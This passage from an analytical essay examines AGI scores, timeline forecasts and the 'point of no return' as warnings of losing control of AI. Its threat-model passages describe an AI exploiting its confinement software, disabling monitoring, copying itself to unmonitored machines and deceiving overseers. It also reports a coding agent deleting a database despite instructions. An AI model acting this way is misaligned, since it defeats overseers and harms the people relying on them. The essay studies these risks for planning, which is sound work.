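Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 only 7%. (The starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

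These numbers have two weaknesses. First, Fourati replaces zero scores with a tiny positive number so that they don't make the whole geometric mean zero, and the result depends on the number chosen. GPT-5's geometric mean comes out at 16% when strictly it should be zero. Second, the measure is very sensitive to small gains in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

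Fourati's approach makes sense for measuring *generality*, because a system with no memory is not very general. But it could be a worse warning than the plain average. A system that was superb at breaking into computers but had no long-term memory would score very low, and that score might reassure people.

### Two systems with the same score

Imagine two AI systems, Locksmith and Archivist, and a simple test that gives equal weight to four abilities:

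| | Planning | Computer security | Long-term memory | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Archivist | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

Locksmith looks much harder to control than Archivist. It could find a flaw in the software that confines it and work out how to exploit it step by step. Poor vision would hardly hold it back, because it can operate most computers through text commands. Its poor memory is a real handicap in tasks that take weeks, though it could keep notes in a file. Archivist might remember every time its overseers checked its work, and even notice a pattern, but it would struggle to turn that knowledge into a plan.

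This holds for active loss of control, but the answer might be the reverse for passive loss of control. A company could come to rely heavily on Archivist, which would remember every customer, contract and meeting for ten years, and might eventually be unable to do without it. Locksmith would be very capable but would not remember its work from one day to the next, so the company could stop depending on it more easily. Archivist's weak planning would limit which decisions people handed over, but they could still hand over more than they should.

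The two systems would score less evenly on the actual AGI Score, which gives planning only 1 point out of 100 and leaves out computer security. Memory storage and vision are worth 10 points each. If both systems earned 50 of the remaining 79 points, Locksmith would score about 55% and Archivist about 68%. Locksmith, the system more able to escape its overseers, would appear to be 13 points further from AGI.

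Locksmith might have neither the propensity nor the opportunity to resist its overseers. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework has a different set of ten cognitive abilities, leave out propensities, including how willing a system is to take risks and how well its values match people's. They say that propensities will significantly affect how safe a system is and need separate tests.

### In defence of the score

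Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason for starting with people, who are the only example of general intelligence we have. Anyone who lists the ingredients of general competence without looking at people has to rely on guesswork or on whatever AI happens to be good at. Psychologists also developed CHC theory long before any AI company stood to gain from it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the approach for this and for being precise about its reference group. It treats the choices made for AI, such as how to adapt and weight the tests, as a separate matter and says researchers should disclose them. Hendrycks and colleagues say they used equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

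Outsiders can also check the score. The definition specifies tasks rather than one fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. Different graders may reach different totals. But they can all test whether a system can retell a story from the day before or solve a maze, whereas the two sides in the dispute over Astra had no agreed test.

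The objection about averages is weaker when we are tracking progress over time than when we are judging one model. *A Definition of AGI* cites studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues which found that many AI capabilities rise with the computing power used in training. If so, we can infer from a rising total that AI in general is becoming more capable, though not which abilities to worry about.

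The most interesting defence is that a low memory score may itself indicate that a system is less dangerous. An AI system trying to subvert its overseers over several months would probably have to remember what it had tried, what they had noticed and which of its lies they had believed. GPT-5 could store none of this in long-term memory. On this view, GPT-5's jagged profile is reassuring, and a rise in the memory score would be a valuable early warning.

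This argument has some merit, but the memory limit may be easy to get around. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people already compensate for missing memory by feeding a model enormous amounts of text at once or attaching a search tool. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them expensive, brittle and unsuited to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although this is a bit like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right to discount such tools in a theory of intelligence. But a warning about losing control should be based on the whole system, because overseers will face the model along with its notes, tools and search engine. Some harmful actions also need little memory, such as an agent copying itself to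 an unmonitored machine, which might take only an afternoon.

### A milestone that could come too late

An AGI Score of 100% is an easy enough milestone to recognise, but loss of control could well come first. A system could fall short of 100% only because it lacks musical judgement, and still be able to disable its monitoring. A lower threshold such as 80% would not solve the problem, because a system can reach 80% with many different sets of abilities, and Locksmith might still score below it.

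A system that scored 100% could learn continually, plan and understand what people believe, which would give it much of what it needs to undermine its overseers. It would also have advantages that the score hardly measures. Aguirre points out that developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and can run it faster by adding computing power. A million fast copies of a well-educated adult would be far more formidable than one. But the score leaves out computer security and the system's inclinations, so a score of 100% alone would not show that loss of control had become likely.

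How much warning the score gives depends on whether someone keeps it up to date. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. A profile published with every major model could show improvements in memory or planning years in advance, which would give governments time to prepare. The two existing scores, the later of which is for a model from 2025, can't provide that warning.

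*A Definition of AGI* also contains the beginnings of an alternative, a list of strategically important kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. They include "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure; "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence; and "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research and development without people. Each bears more directly on control than a scored ability such as musical judgement does, but the paper defines each in one sentence and gives no way to score them.

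## Forecasts that give AGI an arrival date

An AGI Score shows how far AI has come, but people who plan for AGI usually want to know when it will arrive. Forecasting sites, surveys and company founders give dates ranging from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters often have different events in mind, which explains only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

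### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. It combines them into one distribution and scores each forecaster once the outcome is clear. Since 2020 it has asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and, with harder tests, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single AI system has to pass all four tests in a column:

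| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for a person in a typed Turing test, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for a person for two hours, using text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require everyday knowledge | Average 90% on a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each |
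| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari |
| Median, July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
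| Middle half of the forecast | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

A typical college-educated person can easily pass the weak tests, according to the rules summarised in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* The general tests are harder. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, repeats the rule that at least some people can pass them.

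Most of the eight tests have nothing to do with control. The two-hour Turing test comes closest, because an AI system that can fool suspicious judges for that long could probably deceive some of its overseers too. Programming skill helps with breaking into computers, though solving interview problems is very different from getting into a well-defended server. Assembling the model Ferrari has some bearing on whether AI could manage without people to do physical work. But no test covers evading monitoring, copying itself to other machines or pursuing a goal for weeks without help. Passing all eight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be hard to control.

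The Ferrari requirement also makes the second date later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the general definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. AI might be able to do people's remote jobs before it can build the car. In contrast, Sarma and colleagues think that any forecasting site that needs checkable criteria will end up with a narrower target than AGI, so its dates will be too early. Both criticisms can be right, since the question is too hard in requiring robotics and too easy in other respects.

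Metaculus's figures suggest that superintelligence might arrive before "general" AI. The median forecast is that superintelligence will follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. We can't strictly add medians like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it would be unwise to wait until November 2030 to start preparing.

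The medians also move a lot while the criteria stay the same. For general AI, the median was about 50 years away in 2020. It was April 2030 in a snapshot from February 2025, June 2033 that November, and November 2030 by July 2026. For weakly general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026. That date has passed, and Metaculus has not declared that the event happened. One reason may be the Turing test, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes as the hardest of the four weak tests because it is the only one with opponents. Somebody also has to organise such a test, which could happen years after AI becomes able to pass it.

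### One survey, two wordings

The survey mentioned earlier, which produced two very different dates for human-level AI, shows how much a date can depend on wording. The research group AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Different random groups of these researchers got different versions of some questions (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

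In one version, 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In another, 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The instructions for both were to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs for which being human is essential, such as jury service.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

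This order makes little sense. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do the surgeon's job too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, so the result wasn't limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be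 among the last to be automated.

That last explanation seems especially plausible, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 suggestions. Three years later, mathematics is one of the areas where AI has most exceeded expectations.

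The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's median forecast was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

The early tails were closer together. Respondents put a 10% chance on the milestone by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. For anyone planning in 2023, those dates were still four and 14 years away. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the two questions and suggested reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This fairly summarizes the researchers' answers, but it treats the difference in wording as ordinary uncertainty about the future.

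### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

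This definition is much more precise than the one in OpenAI's charter, although nobody has a test for every occupation. The institute therefore asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, so the answers are forecasts of the panel's future opinion. After critics raised a similar point about the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded a finding that had presented a forecast of how panellists would vote as a plain 23% probability.

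Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that the panel agrees at some point, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would do so before 2100. If we multiply the experts' figures by 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to 40%, and it passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it means that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said.

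The experts' median is about 20 years later than the median Metaculus gave for general AI a few months afterwards. The panel was forecasting AI that beats excellent professionals in every office job, while Metaculus's forecasters were forecasting AI that passes four tests. The groups also consist of different people, and nobody has asked both groups both questions, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute's own post is inconsistent too, because a footnote defines AGI as AI that outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

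### Predictions from inside the companies

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also described AI that can use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

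Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 essay by a group that studies how to control AI, made this prediction testable. In the essay, powerful AI means AI that could do virtually all AI research and development without people, most remote scientific research, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The essay also worked backwards to earlier signs, such as AI speeding up research engineers about fivefold by September 2026 and doing virtually all of their work by December. People inside the companies could check these signs fairly easily, but outsiders would find it harder.

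It was also unclear how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other statements used words like "could". The essay assumed about 50% and estimated 6% itself, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than the trend in METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The trend pointed to about three hours for software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR measured a horizon of three hours and six minutes in May. That weakens the essay's main argument for such a low estimate, but it is far from showing that AI will automate its own development by early 2027.

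Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts what he calls "Minimal AGI", an AI agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. He has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. Minimal AGI and powerful AI could both appear in a headline as "AGI by 2028", even though Minimal AGI has to match ordinary people and powerful AI has to match Nobel Prize winners.

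The word "minimal" may also make the milestone sound earlier than it is. As with an AGI Score of 100%, AI reaches it only when its weakest ability is good enough, and by then its strongest abilities could already make it hard to control.

Differences between definitions matter more as the forecast dates get closer. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining. For example, a definition that takes two years longer to meet adds little to a 30-year wait but doubles a two-year one.

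Even a capability definition with a number in it can leave a near-term date very uncertain. Cotra, for example, counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". A threshold just below 100% would require only that AI could make some progress alone, and Cotra wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that this had already happened. She expects stricter thresholds to take several more years to meet.

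### How accurate forecasts have been

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because no question about its arrival has been settled by an agreed test. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing.

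Forecasts of narrower events are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

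Todd's own forecasts also missed. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success on METR's tests by the end of the year, and it had nearly done so before the survey closed.

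The forecasts had their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

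Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The old Metaculus median for weakly general AI was also too early, at least as the site's rules define it. The record suggests that forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tests more than its effects on the world. If they have also underestimated dangerous capabilities, a government that waits until the median date to act may well be too late.

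### The case for dates

Dates are useful because institutions plan by the calendar. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law, and a regulator that needs two more to hire inspectors, can work back from 2030 but not from "when AI becomes dangerous". Planners also don't have to agree on the odds. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the scenarios that defence planners use to prepare for serious and plausible events without first settling how likely they are.

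A forecast still has to make clear what it counts as AGI. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two officials who both plan for "AGI in 2030" might prepare for different things if they define AGI differently.

Unlike the claim that "AGI is coming soon", a dated forecast can also be scored, which makes it harder for forecasters to forget their mistakes. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.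 If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, that forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, for a score of about 0.04 or lower, and another quarter gave 30% or less, for a score of 0.49 or higher. One event isn't enough to show who is a good forecaster, though fifty might be.

A forecast could get AGI's arrival date right and still be a poor warning of when people might lose control of AI. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before anybody had seen it outperform people at every task or occupation. That case is extreme, but the commenter is right that control could be lost before either milestone. An arrival date also doesn't tell us what happens afterwards. Metaculus does ask whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the 168 people who answered put the chance at 1%. But its scoring can't reward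 forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, and people could lose control of AI without dying out.

Forecasts of events other than AGI can be scored and used for planning. Forecasters can already predict when AI will reach a given METR time horizon and be proved right or wrong within months, and governments can tie decisions to similar milestones. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

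## The point of no return as the date to forecast

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued that people should forecast the point of no return rather than the arrival of AGI. He meant the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI systems rule the world, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. A government that expects AGI in 2030 and plans back from that year may therefore be using too late a deadline.

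The argument came out of conversations about careers. A five-year doctorate is a poor way to reduce the risk from AI if in four years it will be too late to do anything. Kokotajlo credited Toby Ord with much the same idea. Ord had mentioned climate change, where effects lag so far behind causes that people can pass the point of no return before they see the damage.

Part of this is close to a truism, since the last chance to prevent something always comes before it happens. Kokotajlo's more interesting claim is that AI could take away people's ability to respond, and that fairly weak AI might be enough to do this. Whether that is plausible depends on how it would happen.

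### What AI would have to be able to do

In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent but hasn't released it. Nobody knows how to align such a system, or give it goals people would endorse, and other developers will soon build and release their own. The AI systems might take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them. This example does require superhuman AGI, so a forecast of AGI's arrival would give some warning.

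In the second example, many narrower AI systems spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, but they make so much money that attempts to slow their development fail politically. This requires only that AI be profitable enough to gain powerful defenders, not that any single system match people overall or deceive anyone.

In the third, AI is unimpressive except at persuasion. Rich factions with plenty of data use it to spread their ideologies, until public debate is so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo expanded on this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, pointing out that AI could become very good at persuasion without being generally intelligent. His examples include software that coaches a person through a conversation and software that tests political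 messages on huge amounts of data. Small improvements could matter, because a message that spread 10% better at each round of sharing would reach about 2.6 times as many people by the tenth round. But rival factions would have such tools too, and people might learn to distrust them. Kokotajlo expected public reasoning to get worse only gradually and not massively, and he gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than alignment.

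He published a longer list in December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, to show that the point of no return could come before AI makes the world economy grow noticeably faster. Its last entry is "unknown unknowns", and the other eight are these:

| Scenario | What AI has to be able to do | Must AI match people overall? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains all the important skills at nearly the same time | Almost everything | Yes |
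| An AI agent takes over by political or military means | Win at politics or war | No |
| An AI agent neutralises its opponents | Help convince officials that existing safeguards are enough | No |
| A company or government that dismisses the risk uses AI to get its way | Help people win arguments | No |
| Great powers hoard their AI | Speed up economic growth, though nobody sells it | Perhaps |
| Persuasion tools ruin public debate | Persuade | No |
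| Causing a global catastrophe becomes easy | Cause one, or help someone else to | No |
| AI speeds up research so much that dangerous inventions arrive before earlier ones have affected the economy | Research and development | Perhaps |

Kokotajlo had several reasons to think political power might come before economic effects. A single very smart AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it would be far too expensive to use in place of many workers. Factories also take years to build, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and he allowed that the point of no return might equally come years after growth speeds up. In a later review of his own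 post, he said more firmly that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes first.

A list of ways something could happen doesn't tell us how likely it is, but Kokotajlo also had a more general argument. One set of capabilities would speed up the economy after some delay, and another set would bring a point of no return after another delay. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match. The same reasoning applies to AGI and the point of no return, unless all the skills involved turn out to depend on the same underlying progress.

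Some of these scenarios don't involve loss of control of AI. When a government uses AI tools to win an argument, people direct the AI throughout, and those same people may cause a global catastrophe. At Kokotajlo's point of no return, the people trying to reduce the risk lose their influence, which could happen while other people still have AI firmly under control.

### The ball and the net

In LessWrong's review of its 2020 posts, one reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The reviewer gave the example of a 1 kg ball accelerating downwards at 9.8 m/s² and asked when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground.

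We can't say when a falling ball passes the point of no return until we know what we can use to stop it. Suppose we have a net that holds as long as the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, is below some limit. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. A net with a limit of 19.6 kg·m/s can stop the ball during the first 2 seconds of its fall, and a net with a limit of 49 kg·m/s can stop it during the first 5. Since the point of no return depends on the net, we can't work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

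If the ball is dropped from 100 metres, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg·m/s. The stronger net could catch it at any point in the fall, so its owner never passes a point of no return before the ball lands. If putting a net in place takes 1.5 seconds, the weaker net's owner has only half a second to decide.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that his post had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group of people with some influence that could shrink drastically. The reviewer still objected that in the real world influence is lost in countless small steps, so there is probably no identifiable point at which it ends. A pessimist might say that people lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Another commenter suggested that if AI can't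 be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his plans for a computer. Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring from the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone.

This deals with Babbage, but it doesn't supply the net. To get a date, we need to know what the group could do. Using L for loss of control again, we can define a group's influence at time t as

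influence(t) = P(L | the group does nothing) − P(L | the group starts its best plan at t)

Suppose the chance of loss is 30% if the group does nothing. Its best plan would cut this to 10% if started today, 20% if started in two years and 28% if started in four. Its influence is therefore 20 percentage points today, 10 in two years and 2 in four. The point of no return comes in two years if we define it as when half of today's influence has gone, and in four if we define it as when nine-tenths has gone. The date depends on the group, the plan and the fraction, so a forecast is unclear unless it specifies all three.

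Influence could also rise. One commenter observed that people trying to shape the future of AI today know little about what will help, and will know more later. If researchers learned how to check what goals an AI system has, or a bad accident frightened legislators, a plan started in two years might work better than one started now. Kokotajlo allowed for influence that fades slowly, but a *last* date for action is much harder to identify if influence can recover.

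### What survives of the argument

Kokotajlo's advice still works if we replace the single date with a separate deadline for each plan. Suppose that, if nobody acts, people will lose control of AI in 2035. Diplomats who need six years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force have to start by 2029. A parliament that needs three years to set up a licensing system has to start by 2032. A president who can order data centres to shut down within weeks might have until late 2034, provided people still obey the order. Forecasters can publish when they expect control to be lost without action, including the chance that it happens much earlier, and each planner can subtract the time their own plan needs.

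The reviewer's objection also doesn't address Kokotajlo's more interesting claim, that AI could change these deadlines without changing when the threat arrives. If persuasion tools made politics so bitter that the licensing law took ten years instead of three, parliament would have needed to start in 2025. It would have missed its deadline because of AI that was good at little besides persuasion, even though forecasts of AGI hadn't changed.

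The point of no return is a poor milestone, however, because nobody could be sure at the time that it had passed. By definition it leaves no time to act, at least for the group concerned. Passing it also doesn't make loss of control likely, since people could lose all influence over a 5% risk that never happens. Its one strength is that it can't come after control is lost, because nobody can prevent a loss that has already happened. It is therefore a good reason to choose early milestones, but people need to watch for something that comes before it.

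### How much control, and for how long

A deadline also depends on what people are trying to prevent. Stix and colleagues read 130 works, many of them about the future of AI, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the harm. The researchers rated these 12 by severity, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun.

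They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

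The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict, all of them extinctions. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that writers use "loss of control" only for events above a certain size. That may be partly because people who write AI scenarios seldom describe small accidents.

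The two axes are a good idea, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a single line, and the chart can't show an event that is mild but permanent. One such event would be an AI system that copies itself across the internet and does little harm, but that nobody can remove. It would count as loss of control under the Singapore Consensus definition, because nobody would have a clear path to regaining control. It has no obvious place among Apollo's three degrees, because people can easily contain a deviation and the other two involve more damage.

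The point of no return depends on the degree of loss of control. After a deviation there may be none, because somebody can restore the database from a backup. In a bounded case, it depends on how much loss people are willing to accept to regain control. A government might be physically able to switch off servers that hospitals rely on long after it has become unwilling to. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when people lost control, and even harder to predict when they will.

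Stix and colleagues also describe an earlier stage, a state of vulnerability. AI systems reach it when they have, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something goes wrong, whether through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. This stage is more useful to forecast than the point of no return because people can still act after it begins. Stix and colleagues think that society might hold itself in this state indefinitely with careful testing, close monitoring and emergency plans. But researchers don't agree on which capabilities are sufficient, or at what level, so nobody can yet say exactly when the state begins.

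### Control as getting what people set out to get

Most writers on loss of control never define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

On this account, control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which researchers in cybernetics call requisite variety. And the people and systems they rely on must have goals that fit with their own. A thermostat with a heater too small for the building lacks capacity, however accurately it measures the temperature.

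AI can damage any of the four without being very clever. One of the paper's examples is a court flooded with fake evidence made with AI. Suppose the court can check 50 disputed recordings a month and usually gets 20. If AI tools raise the number to 500, the court can check only a tenth of them, and its verdicts become unreliable. The judges have lost some control, but no AI system has gained any, and the software only had to make convincing recordings. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

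That conclusion supports the argument for watching capabilities, but only in a weak sense of "loss of control". By this definition, people lose some control whenever a new technology defeats their plans, so a forecast that AI will cause loss of control is already true and useless as a warning. Chin and colleagues partly deal with this problem by insisting that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The court may have lost control of its evidence while parliament can still pay for more forensic experts. A loss at one level is much more serious when nobody at a higher level can correct it, and that would be a sensible place to look for a point of no return.

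The definition also distinguishes an AI system escaping everyone's control from people losing the ability to steer their own societies, which people often treat as the same event. After an AI system escapes, farmers, hospitals and parliaments might still be able to do what they set out to do, at least for a while. People might also lose the ability to steer their societies while every AI system does what its owner asks.

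### When there may be no date

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second of these could happen to humanity as a whole. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore what people want for long.

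AI that replaces human labour and judgement weakens the second reason, and then the first. As money and influence move towards AI-run businesses, those businesses can shape politics and culture, which affect how people vote and what they buy. Competition discourages companies from holding back, because one that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. This can happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden jump in capabilities. In the milder version, people's share of power shrinks but they may be richer than ever, while in the worse one they can no longer get the resources they need.

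The point of no return might have no specific date. For example, a state might get 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20% from taxes on AI companies, with 3 percentage points moving from the first source to the second each year. After 20 years, the shares would have swapped, and a general strike would threaten only 20% of the state's revenue instead of 80%. Even if elections took place on schedule throughout, citizens would have much less power over their government, but they would not have lost it in any particular year. Annual figures on the state's revenue sources would still show the trend.

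People who have little influence may not yet have passed the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. The citizens in the example meet the first condition to some degree. Whether they meet the second depends on whether they could still vote for a government that would, say, take a large public stake in the AI companies, and whether that government could enforce its decision.

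Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that things would go so smoothly, because Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows or reverses it. People who lose their jobs and influence tend to organise and fight back, and the expectation of very powerful AI might cause serious conflict before such AI exists. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast of a point of no return is especially prone to this, because people who believe it may rush to act before the date or give up once it has passed.

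Jedlička is right that resistance could redirect the process, and a scenario without any resistance is hard to believe. But Kulveit and colleagues have a strong reply: the process weakens people's means of resisting. Strikes, for example, lose power as employers need fewer workers. The possibility of resistance therefore makes permanent disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't make it safe to wait.

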